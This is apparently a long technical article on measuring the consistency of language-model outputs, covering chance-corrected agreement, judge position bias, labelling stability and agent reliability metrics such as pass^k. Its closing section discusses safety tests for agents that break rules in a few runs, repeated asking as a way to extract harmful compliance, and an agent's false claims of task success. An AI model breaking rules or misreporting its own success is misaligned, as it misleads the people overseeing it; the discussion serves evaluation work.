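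Items often come in groups, such as ten rewordings of each of 100 requests. If the assistant treats all ten alike, the 1,000 items carry only as much information as 100, and resampling them one by one makes the interval about three times too narrow. The evaluator should resample whole groups, or resample groups and then items within each group. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) used data from 53 students, each of whom had models answer a set of questions 50 times per question. Ding resampled students and then questions within each student's set. Some students shared questions, so Ding also resampled by question as a check.

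An evaluator can compare two models by drawing the same items for both in each resample and computing the difference between their scores. If the evaluator cares only about one fixed set of items, such as a company's 200 standard test prompts, intervals from resampling items are too wide. The evaluator can instead use a jackknife that leaves out one run at a time, which reflects only the variation between runs.

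### Stored answers and changing models

If a provider returns a stored answer instead of generating a new one, the model looks perfectly consistent. Zhou and colleagues couldn't rule this out for their own data. At a temperature well above zero, long answers rarely come out word for word the same, so identical long texts in the saved output suggest that the provider returned stored answers. This test doesn't work for short answers such as "B". The evaluator should turn off response caching where the provider permits it.

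A change to the model between runs usually lowers agreement. Ding's students didn't record the exact model versions or the times of their runs, and Ding later repeated part of the study with a logged version. With timestamps, the evaluator can check whether runs made an hour apart agree more than runs made a week apart.

### Unreadable and missing answers

In *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*, Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 14 models label 1,350 news articles as positive or negative for a company's share price, five times each. About 2.4% of the answers were invalid, such as "neutral". If a model gives two "positive" answers and three invalid ones, dropping the invalid ones gives 100% agreement. The paper's stricter measure divides the two matching valid answers by all five, which gives 40%.

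How invalid answers are handled can reverse a ranking. Phi-4-mini gave invalid answers 6.2% of the time, and GPT-4o almost never did. Phi-4-mini gave the same valid label in all five runs for 88.1% of articles, compared with 92.3% for GPT-4o. Yet Phi-4-mini had the higher Krippendorff's alpha (0.97 against 0.93), which leaves out invalid answers. Feng and colleagues keep invalid output as a separate category, as in step 2. This is the better default because someone who runs the model again will also get invalid answers. An evaluator should also report the rate of invalid answers, since a model that always gives unreadable answers to the same items is consistent even though those answers are useless.

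The evaluator can leave out answers that are missing for reasons unrelated to the item, such as a network failure. Keeping only complete items wastes a lot of data. With five runs and half of all labels missing at random, only about one item in 32 is complete. In simulations of such cases, Zapf and colleagues found that Fleiss' kappa from complete items was about 25% too low, while alpha, which uses every item with at least two labels, was off by less than 1%. But if long tasks crash more often than short ones, the remaining labels overrepresent short tasks, which no formula can correct.

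### Temperature zero

In Megahed and colleagues' study, all five runs at temperature 0 gave the same valid label for 76% to 98% of articles, depending on the model. A score measured at temperature 0 describes the model only at that setting, so the evaluator should use the settings users will have.

A high score at temperature 0 is also weak evidence that verdicts will stay the same when the prompt changes slightly. When Feng and colleagues lowered Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0, the chance that two calls with the same prompt gave different verdicts fell from 35% to 0.6%, but their corrected measure of how much the verdict depends on the wording rose from 0.011 to 0.054. A judge that slightly prefers answer A under one wording and answer B under another gives mixed verdicts under both at temperature 1. At temperature 0, it always picks A under the first wording and B under the second.

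### Only one label in use

If the assistant never refuses in any run, the chance-corrected score is undefined. Software may then return an error, a blank, 0 or 1, so the code should test for this case explicitly. The evaluator can still report a raw agreement of 1.00 and an upper limit on the refusal rate, which is about 0.3% at 95% confidence when there are no refusals among 1,000 independent requests.

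The score can also be undefined in some bootstrap resamples. In the example with 200 documents, about 5% of resamples contain no flagged document if the runs share one flag, and about 13% if they share both. The evaluator should report the fraction of resamples left out, because omitting them silently hides how little data there is. Averaging scores across topics has the same problem, because topics where the model never refuses drop out. Counting them as 0 would make the model look random on topics where its answers never changed.

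## Models that judge, label or answer questions

Evaluators rely heavily on judge models to grade free text. If a judge's verdicts change between runs, the benchmark scores based on them can change too.

### Three judges, three runs

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran each of their three judges three times on the same material, at a temperature of 0.6. Besides checking summaries against articles, the judges compared conversations from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn exchanges in which two assistants answer the same questions. Here the judge named the better assistant or declared a tie. The researchers used the 761 comparisons that at least two people had also rated. They measured self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

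| Judge | Checking summaries | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled into a Qwen model) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

With two labels, an alpha of 0.33 means that a new run is 33 percentage points more likely to label a summary inconsistent if an earlier run did so than if the earlier run labeled it consistent. At that alpha, raw agreement would be 66% if Llama labeled half the summaries inconsistent and 88% if it labeled a tenth of them inconsistent.

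The two columns are not strictly comparable, because on MT-Bench the researchers counted a switch from a winner to a tie as a smaller disagreement than a switch from one winner to the other. Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3% of the comparisons. On the others, at most one of the three pairs of runs can match, so raw agreement between two runs was between 61.3% and 74.2% on average. Rerunning Qwen 3 would therefore change the verdict on at least a quarter of the comparisons.

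Adding ten worked examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning, or doing both changed each judge's alpha on the summaries by at most 0.02. On a third benchmark, where the judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, all three judges had low self-agreement on fluency. They may lack a stable standard for fluency, or nearly all the summaries may have been fluent and so differed too little to rank. Raw agreement for each criterion would help distinguish these explanations.

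A majority vote over three runs raised DeepSeek-R1's balanced accuracy on the summaries from 69.8 to 72.3, while switching sampling off lowered it to 69.3. Results for the other two judges were similar. Voting improves accuracy and also makes verdicts more repeatable, although Haldar and Hockenmaier see a trade-off between self-agreement and performance.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that grade essays, found that sampling at a temperature of 0.7 caused between 38% and 100% of the variation in a judge's repeated scores, depending on the judge. Temperature hardly changed the judges' average severity. Averaging a harsh judge's repeated scores therefore makes the result more precise, but it is still too low.

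### An agreement of 85% and a kappa of 0.48

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers, including the leading models of April 2026. The judges made about 541,000 judgments over 118 runs at temperature 0. The study used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, 350 pairs from JudgeBench, in which one answer is objectively correct, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, in which people had marked one answer as better.

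On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human label 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51, an average gap of 38.6 percentage points. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement. They argue that MT-Bench has three balanced labels, so chance agreement is about 1/3, and a match rate of 80% to 85% corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

The arithmetic doesn't work. At a chance agreement of 1/3, a match rate of 85% gives

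(0.85 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.775

and a match rate of 80% gives 0.70. Norman and colleagues also write that balanced labels raise chance agreement, when in fact they lower it.

Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives a quick test of any published pair of figures:

E = (A − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

Raw agreement of 0.85 and chance-corrected agreement of 0.48 imply chance agreement of 0.71. For chance agreement to be that high, one label would have to cover about 82% of the items, which is impossible on a balanced benchmark. The implied chance agreement is between 0.66 and 0.72 for all 21 judges, so the problem isn't an error in just one row.

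The likely cause is that the two figures come from different items. Norman and colleagues leave out comparisons that people called a tie when they calculate the match rate, but they appear to keep them when they calculate kappa. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the study that introduced the benchmark, makes it possible to check this, because it gives GPT-4's agreement with human experts both ways:

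| Comparisons included | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with ties as a third label | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Only those without a tie | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Pairing the raw agreement from the bottom row with the corrected score from the top row gives 0.85 and 0.49, almost exactly the pair that Norman and colleagues report. Of the 36 points between them, 19 come from the ties and 17 from chance. (The chance figures assume random guessing, so a kappa based on actual label rates could differ a little.)

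The published alphas also suggest that ties are involved. On MT-Bench, every judge's alpha is 0.005 to 0.020 below its kappa, which happens when the judge and the human raters use the labels at different rates. On RewardBench, which has no human ties, alpha and kappa are equal to three decimal places.

The other two benchmarks have two labels, and their figures are close to what a chance agreement of one half predicts. Kappa is then 2A − 1, where A is raw agreement, so the gap between the two is 1 − A, the judge's error rate. On average, the judges were wrong on 9% of RewardBench and 21% of JudgeBench, and the gaps were about 10 and 24 points. The gap is smaller on RewardBench mainly because the judges made fewer mistakes. Norman and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps to imbalanced labels, but RewardBench's labels were balanced because they had randomized which answer came first.

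### Both figures from the same items

A raw agreement and a corrected score are comparable only if they come from the same items and the same set of labels, which can be checked quickly with the formula for E. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, for example, two OpenAI judges picked the same winner on 76% of questions, with a kappa of 0.51. These figures imply a chance agreement of 0.51, as expected when two labels are used about equally often.

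Haldar and Hockenmaier's figures may have a similar mismatch. They report that people agree with people on MT-Bench with an accuracy of 0.827 but an alpha of 0.478, and conclude that accuracy inflates agreement. They define accuracy as a match with the majority of the human votes, and 599 of their 761 comparisons had only two votes. If a person's own vote counted towards the majority, two people who disagreed would still score 50% on average. An accuracy of 0.827 would then correspond to about 65% agreement between two people, close to the 63% and 67% in the original study for the two turns of the conversation. The human figure may instead leave out ties, since the original study found 81% and 82% agreement without them.

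Haldar and Hockenmaier's comparison of GPT-4 with people is unfair because the accuracies they give, 0.671 for GPT-4 and 0.827 for people, were calculated differently. When both are calculated the same way, GPT-4 agreed with the experts in the first turn slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other, by 66% to 63% with ties and 85% to 81% without.

Norman and colleagues are still right to recommend reporting kappa beside raw agreement. Their results also show that a judge's kappa on one benchmark is a poor guide to its kappa on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, with a kappa of 0.465, and twentieth on JudgeBench, with 0.283. Differences between neighboring ranks on MT-Bench mean little, because the kappas of all 21 judges fall within a range of 0.135.

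### Judges that repeat a bias

Norman and colleagues also ran 17 of the judges three to five times on the same items, with response caching turned off. Average self-agreement was 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B had an alpha of 0.95 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B in Haldar and Hockenmaier's study. Temperature is probably the main reason for the difference, although the studies also used different model versions, comparisons and ways of counting ties.

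Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, with an alpha of 0.992, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 0.988. These two judges also had the strongest *position bias*, a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers in each pair, Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on 18.9% of the MT-Bench pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 12.2%.

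Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between one half and the share of verdicts that favor the first answer, and report 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. That is hard to reconcile with its verdict changing on 18.9% of pairs. If the model picked the first answer both times on all those pairs and chose the same answer in both orders on the rest, about 59% of its verdicts would favor the first answer, a distance of only 0.095. The published figure may be the share of pairs that position decides, so the rate of changed verdicts is safer to use.

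Chance correction can't remove position bias. Suppose a judge picks the better answer in 800 of 1,000 pairs and whichever answer comes first in the other 200. If it sees the pairs in the same order again, it repeats all 1,000 verdicts and gets a corrected score of 1. The correction subtracts only the matches that unrelated runs would produce, so it still counts repeated bias as consistency.

The evaluator has to change the design instead, by swapping the order in the second run and recording which answer won rather than which position. If the judge picks the first answer again in the 200 pairs, it now names a different winner in each of them. Raw agreement falls to 0.80, and the corrected score falls to 0.60 if the two answers win equally often. Applying the same calculation to JudgeBench gives these approximate scores:

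| Judge | Self-agreement, same order | Verdicts that change with the order | Corrected agreement across orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.98 | 2.0% | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.97 | 2.2% | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.92 | 21.9% | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.89 | 25.3% | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.98 | 36.7% | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 38.0% | 0.24 |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro are equally repeatable when the order stays fixed, but only Gemini's verdicts survive a swap.

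Position bias has been known since the first studies of model judges. In the 2023 MT-Bench study, GPT-4 was the only judge that gave consistent verdicts on more than 60% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of two very similar answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four newer judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. The share of pairs in which a judge chose the same position both times ranged from 24% (GPT-OSS-120B) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1).

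These rates need a chance baseline too. A judge that picked each verdict at random, with equal odds, would choose the same position twice in about half of the pairs. DeepSeek's 53% could therefore come from a strong position bias on about half of the pairs, from nearly random verdicts, or from a mixture of the two. Repeating each order several times would distinguish these cases, because verdicts within an order stay the same under a strong position bias but vary if they are random.

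*The Coin Flip Judge?* shows why a verdict's label has to identify the answer rather than its position. It reports that GPT-4o-mini favored the first answer, "A", on 21 of 29 questions over 50 trials each, but its protocol randomized the order of the answers in every trial. If A means one fixed answer, a majority for A shows a preference for that answer and is not evidence of a position preference. If A means whichever answer came first, a judge that returned A every time was ignoring the answers, and the study's low rate of changed verdicts would be evidence of bias rather than consistency.

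Agreement between repeated runs also can't show whether a judge applies the same standards as others. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of items the same score in all three runs at temperature 0, with an intraclass correlation of 0.977, but the alpha between the study's two judges was only 0.627.

### Labels for news articles and case records

Researchers also use models to label large collections of text. Megahed and colleagues had 14 models label 1,350 news articles five times each, and they did correct their stability figures for chance. They reported five coefficients, including Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and AC1, and the choice of coefficient made almost no difference. The least consistent model, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, scored about 0.85 and the most consistent, Gemma 3 27B, about 0.99 on each coefficient the software could compute.

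The coefficients agree because the researchers selected equal numbers of positive and negative articles, which puts chance agreement near one half under every definition. Of the 10,000 articles they started from, 71% were positive. With that split, chance agreement for kappa would be about 0.59, so the same raw agreement would give a slightly lower kappa and a slightly higher AC1.

High stability didn't make the labels useful for predicting prices. For all 14 models, the labels correctly predicted whether a share would beat the S&P 500 index on the next trading day about half the time. The models matched the news provider's own labels, which come from keyword rules, on 76% to 88% of articles. Gemma 3 1B had the highest match, at 88%, although it was less consistent than Gemma 3 27B, which matched 82%.

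Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*, did not correct their stability figures. They used an open model with 20 billion parameters to read reports of child-welfare investigations and record which drugs the reports described. About 15,000 records appeared in two separate data extractions, so the model labeled them twice, at a temperature of 0.2. The paper gives only raw agreement, but it also publishes the counts, which are enough to calculate a corrected score:

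| Label | Present in both runs | Absent in both | Runs differ | Published agreement | Agreement from the counts | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any drug or alcohol problem | 7,707 | 7,496 | 136 | 99.1% | 99.1% | 0.98 |
| Alcohol | 2,272 | 5,346 | 89 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 0.97 |
| Cannabis | 4,258 | 3,358 | 91 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 0.98 |
| Opioids | 1,385 | 6,072 | 250 | 95.1% | 96.8% | 0.90 |
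| Stimulants | 1,647 | 5,576 | 484 | 92.1% | 93.7% | 0.83 |

The corrected scores use pooled label rates, because the counts don't show which run found a drug that the other missed. The published percentages for the four substances are slightly too low. They match a denominator of 7,843 records, which includes 136 on which the runs disagreed about whether there was any drug problem. According to the table's note, only the 7,707 records flagged in both runs should count.

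The claim of stability still holds after the correction, because none of these labels is rare. Agreement is weakest for stimulants. When one run finds them, the other does too about 87% of the time.

In the abstract, Perron and colleagues report agreement of 92.1% to 99.1% across seven drug categories, but the table covers only four, omitting sedatives, hallucinogens and inhalants. An expert confirmed only 56% of the model's hallucinogen findings and 35% of its inhalant findings, and Perron and colleagues say both are among the least common substances in these records. Raw agreement misleads most on rare labels, so these categories most needed a corrected score.

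Perron and colleagues used kappa to compare the model with the expert, and report values of 0.94 to 1.00 for five of the categories. For each category, the sample contained about 100 records in which the model had found the drug and 200 in which it had found no drug or no specific one. Counting all 200 of those records as matches reproduces the published kappas exactly. If they were counted that way, each kappa depends only on the share of the model's findings that were correct, and doesn't reflect any drugs the model missed. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure missed drugs by category.

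### Whether a repeated answer is more likely to be right

Many systems treat self-agreement as a measure of confidence. They sample a model several times, accept the answer if most samples match, and otherwise send the question to a stronger model or a person. Ding tested this on the students' 265,000 samples. The questions came from GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each student sampled at a temperature of 1.0, using either two versions of GPT-4.1 or one version with two kinds of prompt.

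For each question, Ding calculated the share of samples that gave the most common answer and checked whether that answer was correct. The rank correlation between this share and correctness was positive for every combination of model, prompt and benchmark, but only 0.20 to 0.59. It was higher on AIME than on GPQA in every case, perhaps because 50 samples rarely agree by chance on one of 1,000 possible numbers.

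The full GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model on GPQA and had the lowest correlation, 0.20. At least 80% of its samples matched on 77% of the results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate overall, at 52% against 48%. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step lowered the error rate among its high-agreement answers to 28%.

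Correcting for chance would not improve this signal, because the correction keeps a benchmark's questions in the same order. The rank correlation and the set of answers above the threshold stay the same. With four equally likely options, an agreement threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.73 after correction, and 48% of the answers above it are still wrong.

Changing the order of the options is more informative, as it was for the judges. Ding sampled two models 50 times on 48 GPQA questions under the original order and under each of two random orders. GPT-4.1 mini's majority choice stayed on the same option text for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's for 56%. Both models chose the letter D about 15% of the time, regardless of the text beside it, although D should have been correct for a quarter of the questions. Some of the agreement on GPQA therefore reflects the letter of an option rather than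 its text. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy also fell from 50% to 29%, but with 48 questions that drop is uncertain.

Ding also drew ten samples per question from three Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, with at least 80% agreement on 88% of the GPQA questions, but 36% of those answers were wrong. The error rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 20%, and the rank correlation was 0.74. Agreement between models from different companies wasn't independent confirmation either. On 14 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option ten times, when about five would be expected from their overall preferences for particular letters. The samples are small, and a few questions may have wrong answer keys.

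Self-agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling than for deciding which questions to pass to a larger model. In Ding's simulation, a rule that stopped once the samples reached a consensus needed an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate. The best system that used agreement to pass on questions answered 36% of the GPQA questions correctly, compared with 40% when GPT-4.1 mini answered all of them.

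## Agents and rare behaviours

An agent takes many steps to finish a task, and a different step early on can change the result, so the same agent may pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. Evaluators usually label each run pass or fail, so the formulas for refusals apply to agents too.

### Outcome consistency

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent deals with a simulated customer and changes records in a database, for example by canceling a flight. The researchers used only the 26 of the 50 airline tasks that had no known errors. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the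 provider allowed it.

If p̂ is the share of a task's runs that pass, *outcome consistency* is the average over all tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if it always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. Multiplying out the square gives 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂). As with refusals, raw agreement A for a task is 1 − 2p̂(1 − p̂), so

outcome consistency = 2A − 1 = (A − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2)

Outcome consistency is therefore equal to S, or PABAK, which corrects for the agreement expected from coin flips. An agent that passes every task with probability 0.95 has an outcome consistency of 0.9² = 0.81. Kappa estimates the variance ratio, which is the share of variance in results due to the task. For this agent the ratio is 0, because it is no more likely to fail one task than another. An agent that always passes the same 95% of tasks and fails the rest scores 1 on both measures.

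With only five runs, the first agent would score about 0.85 on average, because the formula uses the observed pass rate and so in effect compares each run with itself as well as with the others. A reader can remove this bias from a published five-run score C by computing (5C − 1)/4.

The τ-bench scores also come from only 26 tasks. If one task goes from five passes to three, outcome consistency falls by 0.037.

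### Whether the score is independent of accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues describe their twelve metrics as "independent of raw accuracy". For outcome consistency this is not true. An agent with an average pass rate p̄ can't score below (2p̄ − 1)², which is the score of an agent that is equally likely to pass every task:

| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Outcome consistency if the variance ratio is 0.7 |
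|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 0.94 |

An agent that improved from 20% to 50% accuracy while its variance ratio stayed the same would appear to become less consistent. This may explain part of the paper's finding that consistency has improved little while accuracy has risen, especially on GAIA, where tasks are hard.

Frequent failure may also explain why, in an earlier version of the paper, smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, since a model that fails nearly every task also gets a high consistency score. The researchers suggested instead that larger models have more ways to solve a task, though they do attribute some models' greater consistency on harder GAIA questions to low accuracy. Variance ratios for the same models would help separate the two explanations.

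The paper gives two accounts of how it normalizes the score. The table of formulas divides each task's variance by 0.25, the largest variance a pass/fail result can have. According to the appendix, the metric divides by the maximum possible variance "at a given accuracy level". If that means accuracy on the whole benchmark, the divisor would be p̄(1 − p̄) and the score would be the variance ratio, which would be 0 for the agent that passes every task 95% of the time.

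If it means the pass rate on the task itself, the metric can't distinguish between tasks with mixed results. The variance of a task's results is p̂(1 − p̂), and dividing it by p̂(1 − p̂) gives 1 for every such task, whether it passed once in five runs or three times. An earlier preprint described the divisor as p(1 − p). Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge a mistake in an earlier preprint, probably this description, and the sentence in the appendix looks like a leftover.

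### The case for the coin flip

The coin-flip baseline suits someone who runs one task. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund request in three of five attempts and denies it in the other two. The customer wants to know how likely another attempt is to end differently. That probability is (1 − C)/2, where C is the true outcome consistency, so a score of 0.81 means that two runs of a task differ 9.5% of the time on average. Kappa also depends on how the agent treats other customers' requests, which is irrelevant to this customer.

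The coin-flip score also works for agents that almost never fail. An agent that passes each task 99% of the time has an outcome consistency of 0.96 but a variance ratio of 0, and a user would find 0.96 much fairer.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier for developers to debug and deploy safely than one that fails unpredictably. At 60% accuracy, outcome consistency is 1 for the predictable agent and 0.04 for one that is equally likely to fail any task. At 95% accuracy the scores are 1 and 0.81, and the gap keeps shrinking as accuracy rises. The variance ratio is 1 for the predictable agent and 0 for the other at any accuracy between 0 and 100%.

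The paper also measures whether an agent takes similar steps each time, and the lack of a baseline matters more for this measure. Runs of the same task were much more alike in their mix of action types than in the order of the actions. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when" and see it as a limit on the agents' planning. But an agent that uses 60% of its steps for searches, 30% for reading pages and 10% for code, whatever the task, would have the same mix in any two runs, usually in a different order. Comparing runs of different tasks would show how much similarity to expect by chance.

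### pass^k

Outcome consistency gives a perfect score to an agent that fails every task. The measure *pass^k*, from the 2024 τ-bench paper, is instead the probability that k attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. For a task with pass rate p, that probability is pᵏ.

Pass^3, the probability that an agent passes a task in all three runs, has to be calculated for each task before averaging. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* gives an example in which three quarters of tasks have a pass rate of 0.2 and one quarter have 0.8, for an average of 0.35. Cubing that average gives 0.04, but the true pass^3 is 0.75 × 0.008 + 0.25 × 0.512 = 0.13.

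Raising the observed pass rate to a power also overestimates, on average, the chance that several runs all pass. If a task passes four of five runs, the estimated chance that three runs all pass is 0.8³, or 0.51. But only four of the ten possible sets of three runs consist entirely of passes, so the unbiased estimate is 0.40.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, used pass^k for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They ran each task in the benchmark OSWorld three times:

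| Model | Single-run pass rate | pass^3 | Chance that the next two runs pass after one pass | pass^3 corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.702 | 0.612 | 87% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 0.576 | 0.454 | 79% | 0.68 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 0.508 | 0.357 | 70% | 0.60 |

The last two columns are calculations from the published figures. The fourth divides pass^3 by the single-run rate. The fifth uses the fact that pass^k has a natural floor and ceiling. An agent equally likely to pass every task has a pass^k of p̄ᵏ, and one that always passes the same tasks has a pass^k of p̄, so the corrected score is

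(pass^k − p̄ᵏ) / (p̄ − p̄ᵏ)

For k = 2, this equals the variance ratio. By this measure, the best model is also the most consistent, though the differences are modest.

The correction changes how to read one of the paper's experiments. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the task instructions to state the success criteria explicitly, and pass^3 rose for all three models. Claude's corrected score also rose, from 0.75 to 0.83. Kimi passed more often, but its passes became slightly less repeatable. Its pass^3 rose from 0.357 to 0.382, but its corrected score fell from 0.60 to 0.55 because its single-run pass rate rose faster, from 0.508 to 0.555.

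Removing sampling randomness did not make the agents reliable. The researchers ran three smaller models at temperature zero, with routines that cancel the effect of batch size. For OpenCUA, pass^3 rose from 0.125 to 0.180, but for a small Qwen model it fell from 0.222 to 0.166. All three models still had a pass^3 well below their single-run success rate. The remaining variation presumably came from the computer, for instance when a page loaded more slowly and produced a different screenshot.

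Purely cosmetic changes to the screen also lowered Claude's pass^3, from 0.612 to 0.557.

### Variance shares and repeated passes

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, report both kinds of figure for the same runs. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt 87 professional tasks five times each, using the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, which awards scores from 0 to 1. The variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task, so the variance ratio, the between-task share of the total, was 0.143/0.183 = 0.78.

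Across five runs of each task, 19.3% of individual runs passed, but only 13.8% of tasks passed all five times. Of the 24 tasks that passed at least once, 12 passed every time, and the other 12 passed in 24 of their 60 runs, or 40%. The agent can still look fairly consistent overall because most tasks never passed, and these add nothing to the run-to-run variance as long as their scores don't change. A user who has just seen the agent pass a task needs the figures for the 24 tasks.

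In that experiment, 25% of the tasks moved between fail, partial credit and pass across runs. When the researchers repeated 50 of the same tasks under the same configuration, 23 of them (46%) did. Something may have changed between the two experiments, such as the provider's servers or the model itself, so a score from five runs made close together may overstate how consistent an agent will be next month.

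A variance share also depends on how many runs the evaluator averages. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework* simulates an agent whose per-task pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a single run, two thirds of the variance is run-to-run randomness. Averaging 20 runs per task cuts that to about 9%. Sediqin and colleagues' 22% (0.040/0.183) is for a single run, so it isn't comparable with a share for averaged results.

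The same paper compares a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on a benchmark of business tasks. The average pass rate rose by 4 to 15 points in all five business areas, but the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, called *pass@5*, did not differ significantly. Training therefore seems mainly to have made the model succeed more consistently on tasks it could already solve occasionally. Even in banking, where the gain was largest, the pass rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks.

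Sediqin and colleagues also analyzed public results for 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a computer's command line. They took the earliest of five runs as the official one and checked whether the others gave the same result. Their counts give the number of tasks that passed every time:

| Model | Passed in the first run | Passed in every run | Share that held up |
|---|---|---|---|
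| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 34 | 72% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 | 26 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 | 22 | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 8 | 42% |

Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 by nine tasks on a single run, but each model had 22 tasks that it passed on every run. The companies and developers who submitted the results chose their own settings and supporting software, so the differences may not come from the models alone.

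### Behaviors that occur in a few runs in a hundred

Safety tests often look for something rare, such as an agent that breaks a rule or a model that complies with a dangerous request. Raw agreement is then high whatever the model does, and so is outcome consistency. Suppose three agents each break a rule in 2% of runs, and an evaluator runs each one five times on 500 scenarios. On average:

| Agent | Violations | Scenarios with at least one | Scenarios with two or more | True outcome consistency | Agreement on violations |
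|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always breaks it in the same 10 scenarios | 50 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Breaks it half the time in 20 scenarios | 50 | 19 | 16 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Breaks it 2% of the time in any scenario | 50 | 48 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Agreement on violations is the per-label agreement, or the chance that a violation recurs when the same scenario runs again. It separates the three agents clearly, while outcome consistency is above 0.9 for all of them. The counts of scenarios also separate the agents and are easier to check. A developer can study the 10 scenarios that always lead to a violation and fix the agent's behaviour in them, but has no such list for an agent that might break the rule in any scenario.

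The evaluator should therefore publish the number of violations and the number of runs for each scenario. If a scenario produces no violations in five independent runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. This limit falls to 14% after 20 clean runs and to 3% after about 100. Rare behaviors are thus hard to rule out for any one scenario, even when the overall rate is well known.

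The difference also matters for misuse, because a person who wants a harmful answer can keep asking. The relevant measure is pass@k, with compliance counted as a pass. If a model always complies with 2% of requests and always refuses the rest, asking again never helps. If it complies with any request 2% of the time, 20 attempts will produce an answer in 33% of cases. The two models would get the same score on a test that asks each question once.

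Larsen's flip rate for refusals, 18% to 28% over 20 replies, has no chance baseline. A model that gave the less common label to each request in only 1.0% to 1.6% of replies would have the same flip rate. Per-label agreement on compliant replies would show how far the variation is concentrated in particular requests. It would have to compare replies at the same temperature, because the 20 replies cover four temperatures and a request that the model refuses at one and answers at another would otherwise count as random variation.

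The grader can also make a repeatable behaviour look random. Suppose an agent always breaks a rule in 2% of scenarios and never in the others, and the grader flags every violation but also a random 1% of clean runs. About a third of all flags are then false, and agreement on violations falls from 1 to 0.67, although the agent's behaviour never varied. Grading the same saved runs twice would reveal this. Sediqin and colleagues ran each task's own grading program five times on the same output and got identical results on all 108 tasks, but most safety tests rely on a model's judgment, which may vary.

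Sediqin and colleagues had two annotators classify 40 false claims of success by GPT-5.6 Sol as "hard" (a concrete defect lay behind the claim) or "soft". The annotators agreed on 36, but their kappa was 0.29. The researchers write that kappa "understates this agreement" because nearly all the claims were hard, and they offer a prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) of 0.80 instead.

The published figures are enough to reconstruct the table. One annotator called two claims soft, the other called four soft, and they agreed on only one of these. Agreement was 0.95 on "hard" and 0.33 on "soft". The annotators reliably recognized the common hard claims, but there were too few soft claims to show whether they could recognize those.

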